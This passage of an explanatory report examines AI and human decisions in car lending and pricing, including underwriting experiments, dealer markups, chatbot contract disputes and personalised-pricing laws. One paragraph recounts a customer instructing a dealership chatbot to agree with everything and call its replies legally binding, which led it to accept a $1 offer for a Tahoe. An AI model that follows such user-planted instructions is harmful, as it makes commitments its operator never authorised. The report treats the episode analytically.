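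The April rule may not apply to dealers, because the CFPB generally has no power to make rules for those that mainly sell and service vehicles, and the Federal Reserve has its own version of Regulation B. Federal enforcement against dealers has also weakened. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices most dealers, has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

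### An experiment with human and automated underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) provides the best evidence on whether people or automated systems make better car-loan decisions. It compared 140,000 loans from a large American lender that had randomly assigned applications to either human underwriters or an automated system. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, even though they carried higher interest rates.

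An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), describes the set-up in more detail, although its authors called it preliminary. The company buys loans from dealers and lends to people with poor credit, at an average interest rate of about 19%. At the end of 2012 it launched a system that could do an underwriter's whole job, including setting the price. Each application then had an equal chance of going to the system or to a person. Random assignment should have made the two groups of applicants alike, so differences in the results came from the underwriting.

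The percentages are relative, and the absolute differences are smaller. About 235 of every 1,000 loans that people underwrote ended in default, compared with 219 for the system. Completed loans that people underwrote earned the company a 26.4% profit on its investment, and those the system underwrote earned 2.5 percentage points more. That is a substantial gain for a company with thousands of loans, but the system still approved many borrowers who defaulted.

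People and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, according to the published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2024). People did worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the system's results stayed fairly stable. In the paper's draft, the gap was largest for borrowers with low credit scores, high debts relative to income and a past bankruptcy.

Human underwriters also did worse than the system near one of the company's lending limits. The company placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters' loans clustered at exactly 125%, and they were 6.4 times more likely than the system to accept loans at that level. Those loans were 40.2% more likely to default within three years than the system's. The underwriters earned monthly commissions and had to outbid other lenders for each loan, so they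 had a reason to make risky borrowers attractive offers that stayed within the rules.

### Whether a person should still decide

The experiment gives serious reason to doubt that lenders should keep people in charge of difficult cases, because people at this company added the least on those applications. An analyst who overrides a model because a file looks complicated may therefore make the decision worse.

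But the experiment compared people working alone with a system working alone, so it did not test an analyst who sees the model's estimate and looks for something the model missed, as in the running example. The draft also had no data on refused applicants, so it could not show whether the system turned away more people who would have repaid. A lender could investigate this by approving a small random sample of applicants just beyond its cut-off. If it lent to 200 people with an estimated 14% risk of default, it should expect about 28 defaults. A much lower number would suggest the model was too pessimistic about them.

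The strongest reason for keeping an analyst is to handle applicants who are unusual in some way other than being risky. A past bankruptcy is common among this lender's borrowers, so a model can learn from thousands of examples. But it would still count a loan that the buyer paid off last week as part of the $600 in monthly debts. Dealers sometimes gave the human underwriters extra information of this kind. The overall results suggest that this information did not make up for the underwriters' weaknesses, but a lender could tell its analysts to override the model only when they have a verified fact that the model lacked.

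A model can also fail when conditions change, because it learned from earlier loans. A sudden rise in unemployment could make a steady job history a poor guide to repayment, and analysts might notice before the change appeared in the data. The experiment ran for years at one company, so it is poor evidence about a sudden shock. Khoei, who studies why lenders differ in how far they automate, notes that some still rely mainly on people despite the apparent advantages of automation.

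If the underwriters approved risky loans because their commissions rewarded volume, the company could have changed their pay instead of replacing them. If they couldn't process so much information, a model's estimate might have helped them. Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, raised both as possible explanations. The cluster at 125% points to incentives, while the decline on complex loans could reflect either.

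Profit is also an incomplete measure of a good decision. Human decision-makers charged 0.44 percentage points less interest, which hurt their results for the company but helped the borrowers. On the running example's $30,000 loan at 7%, that difference would save the borrower about $460 over six years. The lower default rate benefited both sides, since a borrower who defaults can lose the car and still owe money.

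Some people want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. In the Consumer Reports survey, 77% of respondents wanted a right to opt out of AI-driven decisions on major financial matters, its author said on Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast *AI in Financial Services*. Only 18% named speed as a priority. An analyst can listen to an objection and answer for the result, but so can employees who review automated refusals on request, as British law requires.

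Neither human analysts nor AI models are clearly fairer. Analysts can treat similar applicants differently without anyone noticing, whereas a lender can run the same model on thousands of files and compare refusal rates between groups. But if a model is unfair to one group, it repeats that unfairness in every application it handles. Testing protects applicants only if the lender does it, and the CFPB's April rule has removed one of the main federal reasons to do so.

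## Setting the loan rate and terms

If the finance company approves the $30,000 loan in the running example, two more decisions determine the buyer's interest rate. The company's model produces a buy rate of 7%, and a finance manager at the dealership then chooses how much to add, up to two percentage points. The case for relying on human judgment is weaker here than in most credit decisions, because regulators in the United States and Britain have traced unfair car-loan rates mainly to dealerships' discretion in setting them.

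### The buy rate and the markup

Ally Financial's loans worked this way in 2013, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) against the company. Ally calculated each buy rate with its own model, and dealers could add up to 2.5 percentage points to that rate on loans of 60 months or less. The limit was two points for longer loans and for borrowers in Ally's two lowest credit tiers, so a 72-month loan had the same limit as it did in the running example.

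| Contract rate | Monthly payment | Interest over 72 months | Cost of the markup to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (buy rate) | $511 | $6,826 | None |
| 8% | $526 | $7,872 | $1,046 |
| 9% | $541 | $8,935 | $2,109 |

The full markup adds only about $29 to the monthly payment, which a buyer can easily miss, but it increases the total interest by almost a third. If the dealer keeps 70 to 75 percent of the markup, it earns roughly $1,500. The markup pays the dealer for arranging the loan, not for any extra risk of default, which the finance company has already included in the buy rate.

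Competition between lenders does little to reduce the markup. *Competition and Shrouded Attributes*, a paper on the CFPB's website, describes a market in which lenders compete strongly but dealers have significant market power over buyers. If a lender cuts its buy rate by half a point, the dealer may have room to add half a point more to the markup.

### Markup and race in the United States

Borrowers were suing finance companies over racial differences in markup before the CFPB existed. In a March 2013 bulletin, the CFPB warned lenders that ECOA applied to their markup policies. It suggested that they limit markups, monitor them for disparities, or pay dealers another way, such as with a flat fee. *The Regulatory Landscape for Indirect Auto Lenders After Ally*, a law firm's briefing, quotes the bulletin's warning that a markup policy could "alone be sufficient to trigger liability". A finance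 company could therefore be liable for a pattern created by thousands of dealers, even though each dealer saw only its own part of it.

The CFPB and the Department of Justice settled with Ally that December. The agencies had analysed more than 800,000 contracts from one year, leaving out loans with subsidised rates. They subtracted the buy rate from the contract rate on each loan to get the markup, then compared markups across groups.

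| Borrowers | Average markup above that of similar white borrowers | Borrowers affected, April 2011 to December 2013 | Average extra interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.29 points | About 100,000 | Over $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 points | About 125,000 | Over $200 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.22 points | About 10,000 | Over $200 |

According to the CFPB, Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages, about $340 for each affected borrower, and an $18 million penalty. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings. Under the settlement, it could either check dealers' markups every quarter or end discretionary markups.

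The CFPB's findings were about the markup, so they do not show that the buy rates from Ally's model were fair. Buy rates set by a model can also be higher for one group, and subtracting the buy rate to isolate the markup removes any such difference from the analysis. Examiners therefore reviewed approvals, buy rates and markups separately at other lenders, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2014). A finance company should test each of the three itself.

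Congress later rejected the bulletin in a resolution the president signed on 21 May 2018. This left the bulletin with no legal force but did not change ECOA. The CFPB's April 2026 rule on disparate impact has had a greater effect, because the Ally case depended on the results of a neutral policy. Troutman Pepper Locke's lawyers said in August 2026 that lenders still faced class actions over dealer markup in several states' courts.

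### How reliable the estimates are

Lenders generally may not ask car buyers about their race, so the agencies had to infer it. Their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census data on a borrower's surname and address to estimate the probability that the borrower belongs to each racial group. The agencies used those probabilities directly in their statistical models.

Estimating the racial gap in markups from each borrower's probability of being Black works well if dealers charge people differently by race but treat neighbourhoods alike. It can exaggerate the gap if markups vary by neighbourhood for other reasons. Suppose a city has two equally large neighbourhoods, one 75% Black and the other 25% Black, and everyone else is white. Dealers add 1.2 percentage points for everyone in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 0.8 for everyone in the other. Black borrowers pay an average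 markup of 1.1 points and white borrowers 0.9, so the true gap is 0.2. But the average markup rises by 0.4 points as the probability of being Black rises from 25% to 75%. Extending that trend in a straight line from 0% to 100% gives an estimated gap of 0.8 points, four times the true one.

Whether this happened at Ally depends on why markups differed between places. Ally proposed other explanatory factors, but the agencies decided it had not shown that they reflected legitimate business needs. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee later criticised the CFPB's handling of the case in two reports. The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 0.29 points, but the harm remains, because even in the hypothetical city Black borrowers pay more for reasons unrelated to their credit.

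Lanning's later paper, *Testing Models of Economic Discrimination*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of loans. Across millions of records from several lenders, Black customers paid higher markups than white customers on average. To investigate the cause, Lanning combined the loan data with measures of racial attitudes and tested the predictions of several economic models of discrimination. In a summary for the Chicago Fed, Lanning identified dealers' racial animus as the likely source of Black borrowers' higher rates. Like the earlier research, the paper relied on race inferred from surnames and locations, so it isn't an independent check on that method.

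AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) reports Lanning's estimate that Black borrowers paid 2.1 percentage points more on the dealer's share, based on more than 7.5 million loans from 2008 to 2013. That is hard to believe as a difference in interest rates. If the dealer's share was limited to 2.5 points, nearly all Black borrowers would have had to pay close to the maximum and nearly all white borrowers almost nothing. The Ally figure of 0.29 points is more plausible.

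Race aside, dealers' discretion does not seem to make rates more accurate. Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2023), in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, found that markups varied widely between customers and that the information available to lenders predicted them very poorly. They argue that lenders reward dealers for using what they learn in the showroom to charge some customers more. In their model of the market, banning discretionary markups lowered average transaction prices, even though dealers could respond by raising car prices.

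### Commission on British car loans

British dealers had similar discretion until 2021. Under discretionary commission arrangements, lenders let dealers adjust the customer's interest rate and paid them more commission when the rate was higher. *Our work on motor finance* (2019), a report by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers about 1,000 agreements from 20 lenders. After allowing for credit scores and other differences, the FCA found that customers paid about £1,100 more interest on a typical four-year, £10,000 loan when the commission was fairly high than when it was fairly low. It found no such link under flat fees.

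The commission also weakened the connection between risk and price. Customers' credit scores had almost no relationship with their interest rates under one common arrangement, but accounted for about 69% of the variation in rates under flat fees. A lender could therefore have a good model for predicting default and still charge rates that barely reflected its predictions.

A ban on these arrangements took effect on 28 January 2021, and the FCA expected it to save customers £165 million a year. Claims over older loans continued. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited*, three sets of customers argued that undisclosed commissions were bribes or secret profits. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument on 1 August 2025 because a car dealer is openly trying to make a profitable sale and doesn't owe its customer single-minded loyalty.

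One customer, Johnson, won on the separate ground that the relationship with the lender was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act. The commission was 55% of the total charge for credit. The documents suggested that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders to suit Johnson's needs, and did not reveal that one lender had a right of first refusal. The court ordered the lender to pay Johnson the commission with interest. The same problem could arise if a dealership says its lender-matching software finds the best loan but has set it to favour the lender that pays the dealership most.

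The FCA announced a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. According to the FCA (2026), it covers 12.1 million agreements and should cost firms £7.5 billion in compensation, an average of £829 per agreement. To qualify, a customer must not have been told about a discretionary commission, a very high commission, or certain ties between the lender and dealer. Most successful claimants would receive the average of the commission and their estimated loss, plus interest. For loans since April 2014, the FCA estimates that loss by reducing the annual percentage rate by 17%, so a 10% rate becomes 8.3%. If the estimated loss was £700 and the commission was £900, the customer would receive £800 before interest, subject to a cap.

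No one can yet rely on receiving that money through the scheme. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, have challenged it, and parts of it have been on hold since July 2026. The hearing runs from 16 February to 3 March 2027. On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when calculating the 17% figure, and it asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). The correction should change the figure by less than one percentage point and the average payment by less than £10 (Business Quarter, 2026, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*).

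### A standard markup with documented exceptions

In 2014 the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) and two other American dealer groups published a voluntary fair credit programme that limits dealers' discretion. They based it on settlements that the Department of Justice had reached with two Pennsylvania dealers. The dealership chooses a standard markup and starts every loan there. A finance manager may go lower only for a reason on a short list, such as a competing offer, a limit on what the buyer can pay each month, or a promotion open to every customer. The manager records the reason on a form, and someone else at the dealership reviews it.

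Suppose the standard markup is 1.5 points, which makes the contract rate in the running example 8.5% and the payment $533. The buyer shows an 8% offer from a credit union, and the manager matches it. The form records that offer as the reason this buyer's rate is half a point lower than that of another buyer with the same buy rate. Without such a programme, the manager could have chosen either rate and given no reason.

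The exceptions can still produce a gap, even if every form is correct. If 40% of a dealership's white customers and 20% of its Black customers bring a competing offer that earns them a one-point reduction, Black customers will pay 0.2 points more on average. The programme also does not stop dealerships in different neighbourhoods from choosing different standard markups, a pattern that only the finance company is likely to see.

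The programme also does little about the overall cost of credit. A dealer who charges every customer 8.5% treats them equally, but they all pay more than they would at 7.5%. The programme resembles a British arrangement in which the lender set a maximum rate and the dealer earned less commission for offering a lower one. The FCA found this no less harmful to customers than letting the dealer start at a minimum rate and add to it.

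### When software recommends the markup

The hypothetical dealership's matrix gives AI no role in setting the contract rate. Another dealership might want a tool that recommends the markup, the length of the loan and add-on products such as service contracts. The effect on buyers depends mostly on what the supplier designed the tool to achieve.

A tool that applies the standard markup and checks each exception against the written rules should reduce the risk of discrimination. Fatigue and personal dislike don't affect it, and it can remind the manager to consider a reduction for buyers who don't know to ask. A dealership could go further and let software add the same markup to every loan. Buyers would lose the chance to bargain, but this fully automated rate may be fairer than one a person approves.

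A tool designed to maximise the dealership's income is much riskier. Suppose the dealer keeps 75% of the markup, so it earns about $1,580 at 9% and $785 at 8%. The tool predicts that one buyer has a 60% chance of accepting 9% and a 90% chance of accepting 8%. On average the dealership would earn about $950 by offering 9% and $710 by offering 8%, so the tool recommends 9%. Another buyer with the same credit risk has been comparing rates online and has only a 40% chance of accepting 9%. Offering this buyer 9% would earn about $630 on average, so the tool recommends 8%. The buyer who did less research pays about $1,060 more.

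The tool can produce a racial gap without data on anyone's race. If members of one group accept higher rates because they have less experience of borrowing or fewer banks nearby, the tool may learn to suggest higher rates for them. Training it on the dealership's past contracts would have a similar effect if managers used to charge that group more. A popular tool could produce the same gap at hundreds of dealerships.

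Recommending a longer loan can hide a markup. At 9% over 84 months, the $30,000 loan costs $483 a month, which is $28 less than at 7% over 72 months, but about $3,720 more in total. Monthly payments can also make add-ons seem cheap. A $2,000 service contract adds only $36 a month but costs nearly $2,600 when financed at 9% over six years. Any tool that targets a monthly payment can reach it by extending the loan, so the manager also needs to see the total cost.

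Software makes it easier to test the same deal twice with only the buyer's name or address changed. The dealership can do this before using the tool, and any difference in the recommended markup needs an explanation. Comparing real customers takes much longer. If markups typically vary by about 0.8 points around the average, a dealership needs roughly 120 loans in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.29 points. A dealership that arranges 150 loans a quarter, 30 of them for minority customers, could easily miss it. The finance company should make this comparison because it can combine loans from many dealers.

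### What the finance manager checks and records

Before accepting a recommendation, the manager should see every lender's buy rate, the standard markup, and the information the tool used about the buyer. The manager should reject any markup above the standard and any reduction without a permitted reason. If the tool suggests a longer loan than the buyer requested, the manager should show the buyer the payment and total cost of both loans. The buyer should agree to each add-on separately, after seeing the payment without it.

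The dealership should create the record before the buyer signs, because a reason added afterwards may only justify what the tool had already chosen. For the buyer with the credit union offer, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Buy rates received | 7%, 7.4% and 8.1% |
| Standard markup | 1.5 points on the 7% buy rate, for a contract rate of 8.5% |
| Tool's recommendation | 2 points and an 84-month loan |
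| Information the tool used | Credit tier, loan amount, questions the buyer asked the website assistant |
| Manager's decision | Rejected both: markup above the standard, buyer asked for 72 months |
| Reason for going below the standard | Credit union offer of 8%, copy in file |
| Terms in the contract | 8% for 72 months, $526 a month |
| Add-ons | Service contract offered at $2,000 and declined |
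| Decided by | Finance manager, 3:40 p.m., before signing |

The entry about the website assistant should worry the dealership. Questions about fuel economy shouldn't affect a loan rate, and questions about monthly payments may reveal that the buyer isn't comparing interest rates. The general manager should ask the supplier to remove this information from the tool rather than rely on finance managers to reject its advice each time.

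A dealership also has to follow its own policy. Troutman Pepper Locke's lawyers warn that a lender is hard to defend when its written policy and actual practice differ, and the same is true of a dealer. If the policy sets a standard markup of 1.5 points and a third of the contracts have 2 points, the buyer's lawyer can easily use the policy to show which contracts violated it.

### Notices about less favourable terms

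Under the Colorado General Assembly's Act, a higher rate counts as an adverse outcome only if the terms are materially worse than those offered to similarly situated consumers. The terms must also be reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny the person's access to the service, or otherwise fundamentally alter it.

Paying $541 a month instead of $511 probably doesn't meet the second condition if the buyer can afford either. It could if the finance company limits car payments to 16.5% of income. For a buyer who earns $3,200 a month, the limit is $528, so the loan qualifies at 7% but not at 9%. If the dealership's tool recommended 9% and the finance company turned down the contract because the payment was over the limit, the markup would be the reason the buyer didn't get the loan.

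ECOA usually requires no adverse action notice when a buyer accepts a higher rate, so the dealer may need to send a separate Colorado notice if a covered tool materially influenced an adverse outcome of this kind. The exclusion for "differentiated product recommendations" probably covers advice on which service contract to buy, but it is a poor fit for a tool that decides how much each buyer pays for credit.

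The federal FCRA requires a creditor to send a risk-based pricing notice if it uses a credit report to set the terms of a consumer loan and, because of that report, offers materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its customers receive. For a car loan, the relevant term is the annual percentage rate. The dealer must give the buyer this notice before the buyer signs a retail installment contract, even if the dealer immediately assigns the contract.

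A dealer may find the credit score that about 40% of its customers exceed and send a risk-based pricing notice to everyone below it, instead of comparing every pair of customers. If that score were 700, the buyer in the running example, whose score is 612, would receive a notice. Many dealers avoid the calculation by giving every applicant a credit score disclosure, which the rules accept as a substitute. A creditor that refuses the loan and sends an adverse action notice doesn't need to send a risk-based pricing notice as well.

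Buyers learn from the federal notice that their credit report affected the terms, but not what the buy rate was or how much the dealer added. Under the credit-score method, a buyer with a score of 780 receives no notice, even when paying the full two-point markup.

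## Pricing the vehicle and the trade-in

The amount the buyer in the running example needs to borrow depends on the car's price and what the dealership pays for the trade-in. AI can recommend an advertised price for all shoppers, adjust a price for a particular shopper, or give a shopper a price or an offer directly. Software can change advertised prices on its own within limits set by a manager, because the dealership can usually correct a small mistake cheaply. An employee should approve an offer to an individual before it goes out, since the shopper may accept it at once. Approval alone is less useful for personalised prices, because the law mostly concerns the data used to set the price and what the seller told the shopper.

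### The advertised price

In general contract law, an advertisement only invites customers to make an offer. California is stricter with dealers and bars them from refusing to sell a car at its advertised price. In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), the California Supreme Court held that a dealer's newspaper advertisement for a used Jaguar was an offer and a customer had accepted it by agreeing to pay. The newspaper had printed $25,995 instead of $37,995 for a car that had cost the dealer $35,000. The court still released the dealer from the contract because the dealer had acted in good faith and enforcing the sale would have been unconscionable.

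A dealer might get the same relief if its software makes an error of that size. It probably wouldn't get relief for pricing a car $800 too low, but it can absorb that loss. The hypothetical dealership's $1,000 limit on automatic price changes therefore keeps most errors affordable.

In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned 97 dealer groups that an advertised price must include every mandatory charge except government charges such as taxes. The letter, *Deceptive Pricing*, lists other illegal practices, including deducting rebates that only some customers can get, making the price depend on dealer financing, and advertising cars that are unavailable.

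A pricing tool can repeat one of these mistakes in every listing it updates. For example, a $24,000 online price is misleading if the tool leaves out an $800 mandatory dealer fee stored in separate sales software. Software can also prevent these mistakes by adding the fee to each advertised price and removing listings when the cars sell.

The letters make no finding about whether the recipients broke the law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends warning letters about pricing to 97 auto groups* (2026) distinguishes them from penalty offense notices, after which a company that continues the conduct can owe up to $53,088 per violation. But *Auto Dealers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that warning letters often precede formal enforcement. It also reports that Maryland and the FTC obtained $3.1 million in penalties from a dealer that added mandatory fees and required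 buyers to use its financing to get the advertised price.

The FTC's Combating Auto Retail Scams (CARS) Rule would have required dealers to disclose the actual offering price, banned add-ons that don't benefit the buyer, and required buyers' informed consent to any others. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025 because the agency had skipped an advance notice that its procedures required, but the court did not find the banned practices lawful. The Trump administration then abandoned the effort, according to Kelley Blue Book's *FTC Warns Car Dealers About ‘Deceptive Pricing’*, so the agency now relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

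California passed its own CARS law, Senate Bill 766, in 2025, effective 1 October 2026. It requires dealers to state a specific vehicle's total price in advertisements for it and in their first written message to a customer about it. A chatbot's first reply could count as that message. The law also bars add-ons that don't benefit the buyer and lets people who buy a used car for $50,000 or less return it within three days for a fee.

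Another California law, Assembly Bill 325, has been in force since January 2026 and covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more businesses that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence prices. According to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Act prohibits using such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt its price. A used-car tool that several dealers buy, and that studies nearby listings, seems to fit the definition, although using it independently is not an offence. A manager's freedom to reject the tool's recommendations helps to answer a claim of coercion, but it is no defence if local dealers have agreed to follow the tool.

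### When a chatbot's words bind the dealership

A contract requires an offer with reasonably definite terms and acceptance of those terms. A seller can generally withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, and a customer who replies with a different figure rejects the offer and makes a new one. These rules apply even if no employee wrote the seller's message. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being bound.

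Whether a human salesperson's unauthorised promise binds the dealership often depends on apparent authority. The dealership can be bound if its own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the salesperson could make the promise. A chatbot is not a legal person, so a court may treat its messages as the dealership's own rather than call it an agent. The dealership's conduct still matters, because an assistant with a human name that quotes a figure and books an appointment to complete the sale looks more authorised than one whose opening message says it can only answer questions about features.

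The dealership has several possible defences. A customer can't enforce an offer that they knew, or should have known, was a mistake. A clear statement that only a manager's signature makes an offer binding may prevent a chatbot's figure from counting as an offer. That statement doesn't excuse false statements of fact, however, and it is much weaker if it is buried in the website's terms. Most states also require a signed record for a sale of goods worth $500 or more, but an electronic message can sometimes satisfy that requirement, so this defence is unreliable.

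The best-known case did not test these rules. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, to agree with everything the customer said and to describe each reply as legally binding. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership took the chatbot offline and did not sell the car at that price. The episode shows that a customer can get a poorly restricted chatbot to make an absurd promise. It is weak evidence about ordinary errors, because Bakke told the chatbot to agree with him and plainly knew that the dealership did not intend to sell a new car for $1.

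In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ruled for a customer who had relied honestly on the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked it about reduced bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the application.

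Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812, including C$651 in damages. A dealer could face a similar claim if its chatbot wrongly promised a $1,000 rebate and a customer bought a car because of it.

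The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that costs money to someone who reasonably relies on it. It therefore did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. It did not test disclaimers either, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law scholar Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. No US court has to follow it, but its main point about a company's responsibility for its own website does not depend on any rule unique to Canadian law.

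In a dispute that made the news in June 2026, Zack Giacomelli faced a large repair bill on his 2021 BMW X3 and asked BMW Toronto about selling it back. A text from "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 (about US$19,400), according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. Carscoops reports that Giacomelli did not know Quinn was a chatbot. An employee later called to withdraw the offer, and the dealership offered C$20,000 instead. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the chatbot had treated the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car as the price the dealership would pay. The dealership reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

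*Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from Ontario's used-car dealers' association (UCDA), argues that there was no contract because Giacomelli made a counteroffer and the dealership withdrew before any acceptance. But The Autopian reports that the chatbot, Quinn, answered the $28,000 counteroffer with "sounds reasonable" and suggested coming in to "lock in" a deal. On that account, the chatbot may have accepted the counteroffer, though the invitation to lock it in suggests that a step remained. That helps the dealership, as does the association's point that Ontario law requires a written and signed contract. No court ruled on these questions.

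The defence of obvious mistake would have been much weaker than in Watsonville, because an owner could easily believe that a dealer would pay enough to clear the loan, even though Quinn's figure was about $7,200 more than the dealership's later offer. The hypothetical dealership's matrix would have caught the error, because the trade-in offer stays blank until the used-car manager enters a figure. The manager would also need to see the appraisal and the loan balance as separate, labelled amounts. If the screen showed only $27,162.79 and an "approve" button, the manager might repeat the chatbot's mistake.

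Customers are beginning to use software too. CarEdge, a service for car buyers, offers an AI agent that contacts dealers from an alias email address and negotiates prices, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Rewrites the Auto Buying Playbook From Lot to Bot*. If a program accepts an absurd price, a court may have to decide who should have noticed. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's highest court upheld the trades after considering what the programmer knew or believed. That approach suits a program with fixed rules better than a language model, whose programmer can't foresee each bargain it will make.

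### A monthly payment no lender approved

Kern warns in *When a Car Dealership Chatbot Makes Promises the Seller Won't Keep*, an article for car buyers, that the monthly payment a chatbot quotes may depend on a loan length, credit standing or down payment that it never made clear. Suppose the buyer in the running example asks the dealership's website assistant about a $30,000 loan on Saturday evening, and the assistant replies that the buyer is approved at $482 a month. The assistant has assumed a 72-month loan at 4.9%, a promotional rate for people with excellent credit. The buyer's credit score is 612, and no lender has seen the application.

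On Monday a finance company offers a buy rate of 7%. With the dealership's standard markup of 1.5 points, the payment is $533, or about $3,700 more over the loan. The finance company does not have to honour the assistant's figure, because it made no promise to the buyer and did not authorise the dealership to approve loans on its behalf.

The dealership faces more risk because it would be the original creditor. A monthly payment without a rate or loan length is probably too vague to be an offer of credit. If the assistant also stated the price, the 72 months and the 4.9%, the buyer would have a better argument that it made an offer. The dealership could then have to write a 4.9% contract and sell it to a finance company that wants a 7% return. The 72 monthly payments of $482 are worth about $28,260 to that company, so the dealership would lose about $1,740. The signed-record requirement might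 protect the dealership from this loss.

The buyer could also claim for misrepresentation, but the amount would usually be different. Suppose the buyer relied on the assistant and let an 8% offer from a credit union expire on Sunday. Without the false statement, the buyer would have paid $526 a month, so the loss is about $530 over six years rather than $3,700. A buyer who gave up nothing by relying on the assistant may have little to claim.

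Under the FTC's long-standing policy on deception, a false first contact can break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying, so correcting the figure on Monday may not be enough. Federal truth-in-lending rules also require an advertisement that states a monthly payment to give the annual percentage rate and repayment terms. The rules exempt cost estimates for individual consumers, but a standard promotional figure that a chatbot gives every visitor looks more like an advertisement.

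Under the hypothetical dealership's matrix, the assistant would have passed the question to an employee. If the dealership wants instant estimates, a fixed calculator can produce them from a rate and loan length that the shopper chooses. The reply should state the rate, loan length, price and down payment, and say that no lender has reviewed the shopper's credit. The dealership should write this text and let the software fill in only the numbers.

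### Prices based on personal data

Car salespeople have charged customers different prices since the 1920s, according to Impact Pricing, a consultant's blog, and prices for the same vehicle can differ by $1,000 between two buyers on a single day. AI allows a dealer to use browsing history or service records to set an individual price before the shopper speaks to anyone, and to present it as an ordinary listed price.

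The FTC can't prohibit personalised pricing outright, but thinks that hiding it may be deceptive. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, issued on 19 August 2026, calls the practice "a long-established norm in some markets". In others, the agency argues, people expect everyone to see the same price. According to *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, an analysis by the law firm InfoLawGroup, a seller would have to disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data used.

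Dealers could argue that bargaining is a norm in their market. This is convincing when a buyer and a salesperson negotiate in person, because both know they are bargaining, but it is a poor defense of a website that shows one visitor $24,000 and another $24,600 for the same car. InfoLawGroup reports that the FTC's examples of concern include charging more when data suggests that a shopper's need is urgent. Dealerships often have such data. For example, the service department may know that a shopper's car has just failed and will cost too much to repair.

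New York already requires a business to give notice when it publishes a personalised price that an algorithm set using the customer's data. The law covers goods generally, so it can apply to cars. It exempts some financial institutions, and a dealer that arranges loans might claim to be one, but a car's cash price isn't a financial product. A manager who chooses the price after seeing a tool's recommendation might also argue that the algorithm didn't set it.

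The state's pending One Fair Price Act would largely rule out that second argument, because it would ban prices that an algorithm sets "completely or partly", in Greenberg Traurig's summary. The bill makes exceptions for qualifying discounts and for pricing based on creditworthiness. A dealer could still offer every veteran $500 off, but could not let software choose each shopper's discount from their browsing history. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026).

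New York City's council approved a similar ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, according to intro.nyc's bill tracker, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). Connecticut's law will apply to retail sellers from July 2027. MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* described the bill, before it was enacted, as covering all retailers, not just food shops. Colorado's legislature also passed a ban, but Grocery Dive reports that Governor Jared Polis vetoed it.

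| Law | What it does | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach car sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State: disclosure law | Requires a notice beside a personalised price | In force since 10 November 2025 | Probably, for published prices |
| New York State: One Fair Price Act | Bans prices based on personal data, with exceptions | Passed; the governor has until the end of the year | Probably, if she signs it |
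| New York City: Introduction 891 | Similar ban, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed; with the mayor | Probably, if it becomes law |
| Connecticut | Bans the practice for retail sellers; requires other online sellers to give notice | Begins 1 July 2027 | Probably |
| Maryland | Limits personalised food prices at large shops and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 | No |
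| New Jersey | Bans personalised prices for groceries and household goods | Begins 1 August 2027 | No |

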